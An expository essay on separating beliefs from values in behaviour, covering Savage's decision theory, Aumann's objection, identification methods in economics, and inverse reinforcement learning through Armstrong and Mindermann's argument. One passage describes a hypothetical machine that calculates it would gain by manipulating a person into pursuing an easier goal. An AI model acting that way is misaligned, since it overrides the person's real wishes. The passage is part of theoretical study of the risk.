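*Concomitant motor responses facilitate the acquisition of multiple timing priors* (2026) suggests that a movement can help people learn timing priors even when it isn't the timed response. Sixty people saw three flashes and tried to press a button at the exact moment of the third. The interval between flashes came from a short range, 450 to 1,050 ms, or a long one, 1,200 to 1,800 ms, and the color of the flashes indicated which. People always made the timed press with the same finger, but additional movements helped them learn the two ranges. The additional movement may work as a label that keeps the two sets of memories apart. If so, a prior could be a belief about durations and still be hard to learn without the right movement.

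### Evidence from the brain

If people store the components separately, brain activity might reflect them separately. In a 2012 study, Vilares and colleagues scanned people's brains while varying the uncertainty of the prior and of the sensory cue. Uncertainty about the cue affected activity in early parts of the pathway from vision to movement. Uncertainty about the prior affected other areas, including the putamen, a deep brain structure involved in learning and movement. Activity in the putamen also predicted how much each person tended to rely on the prior rather than the cue.

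These results fit separate components, but a person using look-up tables would also have to track which condition applies, and this tracking could produce different signals too. The study compared two kinds of uncertainty, so it provides no evidence that people store a loss separately from a prior.

Recordings from individual neurons show in more detail how a prior affects a response. In *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics*, Sohn, Narain and colleagues (2019) recorded from the frontal cortex of monkeys that reproduced time intervals. Experience with a range of intervals warped how the neurons represented elapsed time, which pulled the monkeys' responses toward the middle of the range, as Bayesian estimation requires. Artificial neural networks trained on the task showed the same effect.

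This mechanism makes a stored prior harder to distinguish from a learned rule. The prior affects behavior by changing how the brain turns signals into responses, and the recordings can be explained without a separate copy of it. A brain that works this way could behave like a Bayesian observer in familiar conditions, but behavioral tests are needed to show whether it could immediately combine the same prior with a new loss.

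In *Selective Encoding of Priors for Flexible Categorization But Not Bayesian Inference*, Subramanian, Pearson and Sommer (2026) point out that a prior may also affect decisions simply by shifting the boundary between two answers, by the same amount however uncertain the senses are. They had earlier found that humans and monkeys use both Bayesian and non-Bayesian strategies. In the frontal eye field, a region that helps control eye movements, they found signals for priors that the monkeys used to sort stimuli into categories, but not for priors used in Bayesian inference. Other regions may carry signals for the Bayesian priors. Until researchers find them, a neural response to a prior is not enough to show that the brain combines that prior with sensory uncertainty.

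## The same confound in decision theory and economics

Economists infer subjective probability and utility from bets, purchases and professional decisions. Subjective probability is the prior, and utility, which measures how much a person values an outcome, corresponds to the loss with its sign reversed. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived a unique subjective probability from a person's preferences alone. The probability is unique only because he assumed that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. Without that assumption, many priors fit the same choices, because a change in how likely a state is believed to be can be offset by a change in how much outcomes matter in that state.

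### How Savage obtains a single probability

In Savage's theory, people choose among acts. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, such as $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a coin lands heads is supposed to consider rain more likely than heads.

Comparisons with a lottery turn this ranking into numerical probabilities. Suppose the lottery has 100 equally likely tickets. If the person prefers betting on rain to holding 59 tickets, but prefers holding 61 tickets to betting on rain, their probability of rain lies between 0.59 and 0.61. Savage's axioms guarantee that finer comparisons are always possible, so the bounds converge to a single value.

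The axioms also require consistent preferences. A person who prefers one outcome to another in the rain must prefer it in dry weather too, and the size of the prize can't change which event they would rather bet on.

Now suppose someone will pay at most 60 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if it rains. They gain 40 cents in the rain and lose 60 cents otherwise, so at that price

P(rain) × (value of money in rain) × 40 = P(dry) × (value of money when dry) × 60

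If money is worth the same to the person in both kinds of weather, their probability of rain is 0.6. But a probability of 0.5 fits equally well if money is worth 1.5 times as much to them in the rain, perhaps because they would need a taxi. The lottery can't distinguish these cases, because a person of the second kind would also be indifferent between the bet on rain and 60 of the 100 tickets. They prefer more money to less in any weather and rank events the same way for large and small prizes, so they satisfy the consistency axioms. Savage's method therefore assigns them a unique probability of 0.6, although they believe the probability is 0.5.

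### Aumann's letter

The economist Robert Aumann objected to this assumption in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published in 1987). He described a man who loves his wife and learns that she needs a dangerous operation. The man can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. Even if he thinks she is as likely to survive as to die, he may prefer to bet on her survival, because he would hardly enjoy the money without her.

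In the extreme case, money is worthless to him if she dies. He would then prefer the bet on her survival to any lottery that pays the same prize with probability less than 1, and Savage's method would imply that he considers her death impossible.

Savage answered that one could describe the outcomes more fully and separate them from the states. The man would then have to rank acts in which his wife dies medically and yet returns to him in good health. Such an act supplies the outcome the theory needs in every state, but nobody can offer it to him, so no real choice can show how he ranks it. Savage conceded that the problem was serious. Tsakas (2025) quotes his conclusion in *Belief identification by proxy*: "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

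Tsakas adapts the example to a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralyzed. If money is equally valuable to her in both cases, she gives him a 90 percent chance of recovery. If it is worth twice as much to her when he has recovered, because they can enjoy it together, she gives him an 82 percent chance.

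Grief alone does not cause the error. Tsakas notes that adding a constant to the utility of every outcome in one state leaves the inferred belief unchanged. The woman may be far unhappier if her husband remains paralyzed, but her bets will still reveal her belief as long as another $100 is worth the same to her in both states.

### Can any assumption restore uniqueness?

*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* applies the trade between prior and loss to preferences among acts. Multiplying each state's probability by a positive function γ(s) and dividing the utility in that state by γ(s) leaves every preference unchanged. In 1987 the statistician Herman Rubin derived a sum over states from weak axioms of rational choice, without assuming that values are constant across states. Each term in the sum combines probability and utility in a single function, and preferences do not determine how to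 divide it.

Checking whether a person's preferences look the same in every state can rule out constant values but can't confirm them. If the woman in Tsakas's example were willing to gamble when her husband had recovered but indifferent to risk when he had not, no utility function common to both states would fit her choices. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs (2021)*, choices can establish that a common utility function exists, but not that it is the person's actual one. The person with the rain ticket passes the test, yet their belief still differs from the one the method assigns.

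Choosing a prize with a constant value is also harder than it looks. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane pointed out in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that Savage's probability is unique only relative to what counts as a constant outcome. Suppose that a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and that a person who values dollars equally in both cases considers the two rates equally likely. They would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the rate is 100. A yen is worth twice as much at that rate as at the other, so they would pay two-thirds of a yen for a ticket worth 1 yen if the rate is 100. An economist who treated the value of a yen as constant would conclude that the person's probability for that rate was two-thirds. The dollar and yen analyses both satisfy Savage's axioms and fit all the person's choices.

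A sensible choice of currency doesn't remove the effect of the person's other financial interests. Kadane and Winkler found in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988) that these interests can distort the answers from several standard ways of eliciting probabilities. For example, an investor might have $100,000 if a share price rises and $50,000 if it falls, and believe that a rise has a 60 percent chance. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to the investor at twice the wealth, they will pay only 43 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the price rises. An observer who doesn't know about the shares would think the investor was pessimistic about the price.

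All the equivalent pairs of probabilities and utilities predict the same choices among the same acts, so an insurer can use whichever is convenient. The choice of pair matters when someone uses the belief for another purpose, such as predicting whether the woman in Tsakas's example will book a vacation for next summer. It also matters in research on wishful thinking. Supporters of a political party may bet heavily on its victory because they overestimate its chances, or because they would enjoy the winnings more if it won.

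### Changing the probabilities

One remedy, which Jacques Drèze began to develop in 1961, uses events that people can influence. This influence, which economists call moral hazard and usually regard as a nuisance, provides extra information because people who can change the probability of a state reveal how much they want that state to occur.

In a simplified version, Aumann's husband can choose between ordinary and better nursing for his wife. His choices among packages of nursing and money show that, as an addition to a package, $100 payable on her survival with better nursing is worth as much as $120 with ordinary nursing. Because both sums reach him in the same state, the value of money there cancels, and better nursing must raise his probability of her survival by a factor of 1.2. Similarly, $100 payable on her death with better nursing is worth as much as $80 with ordinary nursing,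 so her probability of dying falls by a factor of 0.8. If p is his probability of survival with ordinary nursing, the two new probabilities must add up to one:

1.2 × p + 0.8 × (1 − p) = 1

The solution is p = 0.5. If a function γ reweighted the states, the probabilities would still have to sum to one under both kinds of nursing. With two states, this is possible only if γ is constant.

This works only for events that haven't happened yet and that the person can affect, so it can't measure a belief about tomorrow's rain. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues that such influence can be compatible with Savage's framework, although decision theorists commonly suppose otherwise. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, also from 2019, Baccelli disputes the view that the problem can be solved only when people have this influence.

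Edi Karni and others have instead asked people to imagine different probabilities. The person with the rain ticket might say what they would pay for it if meteorologists knew the chance of rain was exactly 50 percent. An answer of 60 cents would mean that money is worth 1.5 times as much to them in the rain, and the economist could then infer their real belief from their real bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a related result for imaginary acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state. The mathematics is sound, but the data are answers about situations that people never face. Someone asked to suppose that a loved one's chance of survival is 50 percent may not be able to set aside what they really believe.

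### Asking for the belief

Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that economists should ask people for their probabilities instead of deducing them from choices. Once economists know people's beliefs, they can infer utilities from choices. Tsakas cites a 2008 study by Delavande that combined women's stated chances of becoming pregnant with their contraceptive choices to infer how they valued the possible outcomes.

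People asked to state a probability may answer carelessly, or say what they would like to be true, if they earn nothing for accuracy. Experimenters therefore often pay them by a quadratic scoring rule, which deducts a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The usual claim is that a risk-neutral person earns the most, on average, by stating their true belief.

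Tsakas shows that this claim also requires money to have the same value in every state. Choosing a report amounts to choosing a bet that pays one amount if it rains and another if it doesn't. The person who believes 0.5 and values money 1.5 times as much in the rain therefore does best by reporting 0.6, the same probability their ticket price implied. Rules that pay in chances of winning a prize, rather than in money, have the same flaw.

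Unpaid reports avoid this incentive, but their accuracy depends on whether people know their own probabilities and state them honestly. The experiments on perceptual confidence give some reason to doubt that they do.

### Choices before and after information

Lu (2019) proved in *Bayesian Identification* that an analyst can recover beliefs and state-dependent utilities from choices under two levels of information, if one is strictly more informative than the other. The analyst needs the frequencies of many repeated choices. If the analyst knows how likely each signal is in each state, one level of information is enough. UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016) describes an earlier version of the theory and its two assumptions, that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that signals change beliefs but not tastes.

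The rain ticket shows what these assumptions contribute. Suppose a barometer reads low on 80 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of dry ones. Two people each pay 60 cents for the ticket before looking at the barometer.

| Person | Belief in rain | Price after a low reading | Price after a high reading | Share of low readings the person expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values money equally in all weather | 0.6 | 86 cents | 27 cents | 56 percent |
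| Values money 1.5 times as much in rain | 0.5 | 86 cents | 27 cents | 50 percent |

Both pay the same price after every reading, so we can't tell them apart using information alone. They differ in how often they expect a low reading. If the barometer reads low on half of all days and people's expectations match that frequency, only the second person fits both assumptions.

The average price leads to the same conclusion. If someone values money equally in all weather, their price equals their belief, and their average belief after the reading must equal their belief before it. Their average price after the reading would then be 60 cents, but at the observed frequencies it is about 56. An analyst can calculate from the prices and their frequencies alone that money must be worth 1.5 times as much in the rain.

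The identification therefore comes from linking beliefs to actual frequencies. Tsakas's comparison of the two methods makes this link explicit by noting that Lu's approach takes the overall distribution of signals from the frequency of observed choices. If people are wrong about how common the signals are, an analyst using the method can mistake their error for a taste. Suppose someone values money equally in all weather but believes the chance of rain is 60 percent, when it actually rains on half of days. That person pays 86 cents on half of days and 27 cents on the others. The second person in the table would produce exactly the same data.

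Varying the sensory noise also changes how informative the evidence is, but at every noise level a change in belief can still be offset by a change in importance. Perception researchers rarely want to assume that an observer's prior matches the frequency of the stimuli, because they choose those frequencies and would then already know the prior. The two-level theorem does not need that assumption because it requires the loss to depend only on the size of the error. Lu lets utility vary freely with the state but requires people's expectations to be right on average.

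In *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data*, Lu suggests applying the idea to hiring before and after a company introduces tests, to lending before and after automated credit scoring, and to medical advice before and after better diagnostic technology. In each case, the new information must leave tastes unchanged. A clinic that has bought an expensive scanner might violate this assumption because it wants to recover the cost.

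### A belief measured through something else

Lu's method needs many similar decisions, so it can't measure the wife's belief about a single event, her husband's recovery. Tsakas proposes having her bet on something related to his recovery that she has no separate reason to care about. In one example, the husband enters a drug trial without knowing it. He has a 50 percent chance of receiving the drug and otherwise receives a placebo.

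The experimenter offers the wife bets on whether he received the drug, which count only if he recovers. Money always reaches her in the same state, so its special value there cancels. Other bets count only if he remains paralyzed. Suppose they show that she would put the chance that he had the drug at 80 percent if he recovers and 40 percent if he doesn't. Her overall probability of recovery, x, has to make these agree with the known 50 percent:

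0.8 × x + 0.4 × (1 − x) = 0.5

So x = 0.25. This includes the possible benefit of the drug, but the experimenter wants her belief without it. The chance that he had the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance that he had the placebo gives 0.10, which is her probability that he recovers without the drug.

Her choices can confirm that she thinks the drug matters, which is necessary for the equation to have a unique solution. They can't confirm that she accepts the 50 percent, considers the placebo useless, or doesn't care which treatment he received once she knows the result. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, which researchers use to replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. If one proxy is unconvincing, another may work, such as a harmless gene that half of all men carry and that is known to be related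 to recovery.

The estimate can be sensitive to small errors. If the wife's 80 percent were 75 instead, the same calculation would give her husband a 14 percent chance without the drug. The method removes the confound in principle, but it works best when the proxy is strongly related to the event.

### When a judge's decisions reveal a mistake

Researchers who study professionals usually have records of decisions but can't arrange bets or drug trials. They may want to know whether the professionals predict badly or have unusual priorities. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, derives conditions under which such records can reveal mistaken predictions. His main example is a judge who decides whether to release defendants before trial, given the risk that they will fail to appear in court.

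In the basic model, a judge wants to avoid both releasing someone who then fails to appear and detaining someone who would have appeared. The best policy is to release people whose risk of failing to appear is below some threshold. A judge who particularly dislikes needless detention sets a high threshold, so a high release rate is not evidence of a mistake.

Misranking defendants by risk is evidence that a judge has made a mistake. Suppose that 55 percent of the defendants a judge releases from one group fail to appear, while at most 48 percent of those the judge detains from another group would have failed to appear if released. No single risk threshold can justify both decisions. The judge could have detained some of the first group and released some of the second, and so released fewer people who fail to appear and detained fewer who would have appeared.

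This conclusion depends on which characteristics may affect how much the judge cares about errors. If the two groups differ only in their record of missing court, and that record affects the judge's predictions but not how much the judge cares about errors, the judge has made a mistake. If judges may also care more about errors for people with certain records, each group can have its own threshold and there is no contradiction. Rambachan proves that when every recorded characteristic can affect utility, the decisions can be rationalized under quite weak conditions, so researchers have to exclude some characteristics from the utility function in advance. They can justify the exclusions with earlier research or the law, and can check how the result changes when they exclude fewer characteristics.

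The researcher also has to know something about how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody observed. A judge might have noticed in the courtroom that every one of them would flee. New York City assigns judges to cases almost at random, so the researcher can use the decisions of more lenient judges to put a limit on how many would have fled.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, and 18 fail to appear. If all 100 had been released, between 18 and 28 would have failed to appear, depending on the 10 who stayed in jail. Now suppose a stricter judge releases 60 of another 100 similar defendants, and 9 fail to appear. Then between 9 and 19 of the 40 detained would have failed to appear if released, which is at most 48 percent, the figure in the example above.

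In a 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. The figure is a lower bound because a judge can predict badly without producing a detectable misranking. It also comes from a joint test of several assumptions, so a judge who predicts perfectly could fail the test if their priorities depend on an excluded characteristic. Rambachan tried a range of exclusions, which makes this less likely.

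The judges who made mistakes mainly reacted too little to the difference between defendants with predictably low and predictably high risk. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's only at those extremes did at least as well as the existing system under Rambachan's measures of welfare. Replacing all their decisions had mixed effects, depending on how the measure weighed missed court dates against detention. So even when we can tell from the data that a prediction was mistaken, we can't tell which errors society should weigh more heavily.

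### Taste or mistaken belief

Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, in which an employer dislikes working with members of a group, from statistical discrimination, in which the employer expects them to be less productive. Researchers often try to separate the two by comparing how an employer treats workers with how productive those workers actually are.

That comparison assumes that employers' beliefs are accurate. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2020) shows, in theory and in an experiment, that researchers who ignore inaccurate beliefs will misclassify the resulting discrimination as taste. Suppose workers from two groups each produce $100 worth of goods an hour, and an employer offers $100 to one group and $90 to the other. A researcher who assumes accurate beliefs will conclude that the employer demands $10 an hour to put up with the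 second group. But an employer who dislikes neither group would make the same offers if he wrongly believed that the second group produced $90, and so would one who believed they produced $95 and demanded $5 to put up with them. The paper introduces "isodiscrimination curves" to represent this identification problem.

Lu's method could make the same error here, since it requires employers to be right on average. A more direct test is to show employers credible evidence of what the workers produce. If the offer rises from $90 to $100, the employer was mistaken. If it stays at $90, the employer dislikes the group or doesn't believe the evidence. The answer affects policy, because information can correct a false belief about productivity but has no obvious effect on dislike.

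Some legal and practical questions don't require separating prejudice from false belief. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the nearly random assignment of New York City judges to estimate the average risk of pretrial misconduct among white and Black defendants. Using these estimates to account for risk, they found that about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates came from unequal treatment of defendants with the same risk, whether prejudice, false belief or both caused it.

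## Why human values and human irrationality cannot both be read from behavior

A researcher can identify a mistaken prediction from a judge's record only if the researcher first assumes limits on what the judge cares about. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face a broader version of this problem. They want a machine to learn what people want by watching what they do, but people make mistakes, and a mistake can look exactly like a preference.

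### Inferring rewards from optimal behavior

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, which scores each state of the environment or each action, and the machine searches for the policy, or rule of behavior, that earns the most reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher who knows the policy and the environment tries to infer the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed it for explaining the behavior of natural systems and for helping machines acquire skills.

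A reward function is often a much shorter description than a policy, and it carries over to new situations. When a road closes, a machine can find another route if it has the commuter's destination, but not if it has only copied the commuter's turns.

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed policy is optimal. As Amin and Singh (2016) restate their theorem in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

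(P_π − P_a) V ≥ 0, where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R

V lists the total future reward from each state, with rewards shrinking by a factor γ for each step of delay. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. In words, no action leads to more future reward than the one the agent takes.

These conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, so a region of reward functions usually satisfies them. The region always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, but this rule gives no evidence that the agent has that reward.

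The ambiguity matters little if the machine only has to imitate an expert. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a machine can imitate the expert by matching how often each feature occurs, even though this does not identify the weights.

### What more environments can settle

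Amin and Singh separate ambiguities that no experiment can remove from those that better experiments can. If four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, an agent will behave in every possible environment as if the rewards were 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number changes only the scale on which rewards are measured, like counting in cents instead of dollars, so this ambiguity is harmless. No experiment can rule out a reward of zero in every state either, so Amin and Singh consider only agents who want something.

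Other ambiguities come from observing the agent in too few environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x and stays there. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. Suppose the agent then settles at y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, as much as x.

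An experimenter who can design any environment can recover every reward, apart from the choice of units. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst ones. For each other state, the agent then chooses between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst. If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best one, the state's reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. One environment can test many states at once, so measuring 100 states to a precision of 1 percent takes about 21 environments.

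Few experimenters have that much control, but the result shows that this kind of ambiguity can be resolved in principle. Extra knowledge can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a recent proof that the reward is exactly identifiable if the researcher knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state.

Amin and Singh's method depends on the agent choosing optimally. Researchers have also studied agents who fall short of this in a known way, such as by choosing better actions only more often than worse ones. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) determined how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each of the most common models of behavior, and how far real behavior can depart from a model before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

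Knowing how someone is irrational is not always enough to infer what is best for them from their behavior. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would wait 31 days for $110 rather than 30 days for $100. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that the behavior of agents who discount this way is generally not enough to identify the policy that would be best for them.

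### Mistakes as the main problem

With people, the researcher doesn't know the flaw in advance. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a researcher with unlimited computing power and all possible behavioral data, in a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He considered it a wide open problem to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, even with these resources.

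Christiano argued that a machine can outperform people only if it can identify the mistakes in their behavior. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets the machine imitate that person. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but better predictions do not show which of the person's decisions to correct. Christiano therefore called the model of human error "the main affair". Simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

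### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a formal argument. It starts from three premises:

- A person consists of a reward function R, which states what they want, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs.
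- The researcher sees only the policy π, and knows it completely.
- A planner and a reward are a possible explanation of the person if p(R) = π.

Any reward fits any observed policy, because there is always a planner that outputs that policy whatever reward it receives.

Observing the person in more environments does not help, because the policy already covers what they would do in every situation. A planner can offset a reward much as a prior can offset a loss, but the planner is less constrained because it can be any function from rewards to policies.

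Suppose a person never buys chocolate in a shop but always eats it when they find some in their kitchen. A friend might say the person wants to avoid chocolate but gives in to temptation at home. The table compares that explanation with four others. The reward columns list the reward for what the person does, then the reward for doing the opposite.

| Explanation | How the planner chooses | Shop: leave, take | Kitchen: eat, leave | What a machine would do to maximize the reward |
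|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Picks the better action in the shop but always eats in the kitchen | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Avoid chocolate in both places |
| Indifferent | Leaves it in the shop and eats it in the kitchen, whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the higher immediate reward | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Exactly what the person does |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lower immediate reward | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | The opposite of what the person does |
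| Temptation reversed | Acts as the tempted planner would if the reward had the opposite sign | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Take chocolate in both places |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. The indifferent person wants nothing and follows a script. The greedy person wants to do whatever they do, so they never make a mistake. The anti-greedy person hates everything they do but does it anyway.

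All five explanations predict the same behavior in both places. Their consequences differ only when a machine takes the reward from one of them and pursues it with a better planner. A machine that accepted the friend's explanation might remove the chocolate from the kitchen, while one that accepted the reverse explanation would fill the cupboards with chocolate.

Everyday explanations can conflict too. This person might like chocolate but refuse to pay for it, in which case they made no mistake in either place. The researcher could test this by offering a free sample in the shop. But if the person takes it, they might either like chocolate when it is free or have trouble resisting any chocolate within reach.

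### How badly a machine could do

A machine that doesn't know the reward function cannot find a policy that does reasonably well under every possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues. Regret is the difference between the most reward a machine could have earned and the reward it did earn. For every policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

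A short argument shows where the half comes from. Let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose it occurs under a reward R, where the best policy earns B and the worst earns W, so M = B − W. If the machine's policy earns V under R, its regret is B − V. Under the opposite reward, −R, the machine earns −V, while the policy that was worst before now earns −W, so the machine's regret is at least V − W. The two regrets add up to at least

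(B − V) + (V − W) = M

so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

In the chocolate example, avoiding chocolate in both places earns 2 under the temptation reward, and taking it in both earns 0. A machine that copies the person earns 1. Its regret is therefore 1 under both that reward and its reverse, and no other policy can guarantee a lower regret.

The bound concerns the worst case, so a machine that considered the reversed reward very unlikely could reasonably ignore it. But even a small probability can matter if the machine can change people. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that could manipulate someone into pursuing an easier goal. Suppose the machine can get a reward of 10 by serving the person's ordinary wishes, but it assigns a 1 percent probability to the hypothesis that whatever the person pursues after manipulation is what they truly want. If manipulation yields 1,000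 under that hypothesis and 2 by the ordinary standard, its expected reward is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 2, or about 12, so the machine would choose to manipulate the person.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve the problem here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

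A program for any planner and reward that fit the policy also provides a program for the policy, since it only has to apply the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. In the other direction, a program for the policy needs only a short addition to produce a degenerate explanation. For the indifferent planner, the addition is "output this policy and ignore the reward". For the greedy one, it is "give 1 for the action this policy takes and 0 for any other". Putting the two steps together gives

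complexity of a degenerate explanation ≤ complexity of the simplest explanation + a constant

The constant depends on the programming language but not on the person.

Reversing an explanation also adds little complexity. It takes one minus sign on the reward and another inside the planner, which turns a search for the best action into a search for the worst. A preference for simpler explanations therefore barely helps distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

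How much a small difference in program length matters depends on how one applies the razor. In a common version, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability. An explanation 20 bits longer than its rival is then about a million times less probable, even if both programs run to millions of bits. So if the human-like explanation were the simplest by 20 bits, one could identify it with the razor. The proof that degenerate explanations are nearly the simplest doesn't rule this out. The result about reversal is more robust, because two minus signs might add only a few bits, and a difference of three bits would give odds of just 8 to 1 that the values the machine infers have the right sign.

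### Is the human-like explanation more complex?

To show that Occam's razor favors a degenerate explanation, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that the human-like explanation is clearly longer. They conjecture that it is and give three supporting arguments.

A human-like explanation has to specify every bias in detail. In a well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to say why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person. By contrast, the degenerate explanations imply a trivial account of bias. The indifferent and greedy people have no regrets, and the anti-greedy person does as badly as possible at every step.

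Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Choosing one human-like explanation therefore seems to require information that is not in the policy. The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple method of separating values from errors without finding one.

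None of these arguments is conclusive. The policy is also enormously complex, because it is the product of a brain and a lifetime of experience. If behavior comes from something like a planner working on something like a reward, a human-like explanation could contain all those details about bias and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior. The failed search is also weak evidence. Physicists have not found a complete theory of the universe either, and few people conclude that its laws must be more complex than a list of everything that happens.

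The truth of the conjecture depends on whether the shortest program for human behavior contains parts that we would recognize as wants and errors. If it does, the human-like explanation is close to the simplest, and the conjecture is false. If behavior comes from many interacting processes with no clear boundary between wants and errors, as Christiano suggests, then someone has to add the boundary, which takes extra information.

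The paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, and the referees raised similar doubts. In the published reports (NeurIPS, 2018), one referee objected that the submitted version assumed without justification that human biases are complex even for someone who knows the policy, and warned that the constants in the proof could be large, which would make "among the simplest" a weak claim. A written response persuaded this referee on the first point, but the referee still saw little new in the regret bound and recommended emphasizing the simplicity result instead. Another referee complained that the paper made strong claims about human behavior without any human data, and noted that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity.

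### Does the argument prove too much?

The same reasoning seems to apply to physics, where scientists explain events by laws and initial conditions. A degenerate theory could have empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event in history. This theory need be only a few symbols longer than the shortest program that generates that history. If Occam's razor still works in physics, perhaps it also works for preferences.

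The comparison with physics fails when a machine is meant to help people. Physicists mostly want to predict events, so two theories that make the same predictions serve them equally well. Occam's razor can likewise help a machine predict what a person will do. But to help that person, the machine has to separate the person's reward from their planner and combine the reward with a better planner. Explanations that predict the same behavior then lead to opposite advice.

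Physicists sometimes make a similar separation when they keep a theory's laws and ask what would have happened under different initial conditions. The degenerate theory wrongly predicts that nothing would have changed. Experiments can expose this error by creating new initial conditions, but nobody can change a person's reward function while keeping their planner fixed and then watch what they do.

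### The choice of language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the human-like explanation and every other explanation takes a very long program. Their result therefore applies only to what they call reasonable languages, in which short programs can apply a planner to a reward, reverse a sign or build a degenerate explanation from a policy. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

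A language with built-in words for temptation, regret and self-deception might make the human-like explanation short. But its designer would have supplied much of the missing information by deciding what those words mean. People may reason about one another in something like this language, which would explain why the friend's account of the chocolate feels simple.

Counting computing time as well as program length doesn't help either. The greedy planner looks slow because it has to run the policy once for every possible action, but the indifferent planner runs it only once and so is about as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered penalizing only the planner's complexity or only the reward's. Each penalty leaves a degenerate explanation in place, because the greedy explanation has a very simple planner and the indifferent one has the simplest possible reward.

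### Which planners to allow

The argument's easiest assumption to criticize is that a planner can be any function from rewards to policies. A function that outputs the same policy for every reward is hardly a planner. Readers of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a forum version of the argument, suggested allowing only planners that achieve their reward much better than chance, run quickly and work with a simple reward.

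These restrictions rule out every degenerate explanation in the table. The indifferent person has no reward to achieve, and the anti-greedy person does worse than chance. The greedy person's reward is as complex as the whole policy, so it isn't simple. The reversed temptation is also ruled out, because someone who loves chocolate and leaves it in the shop does no better than chance overall.

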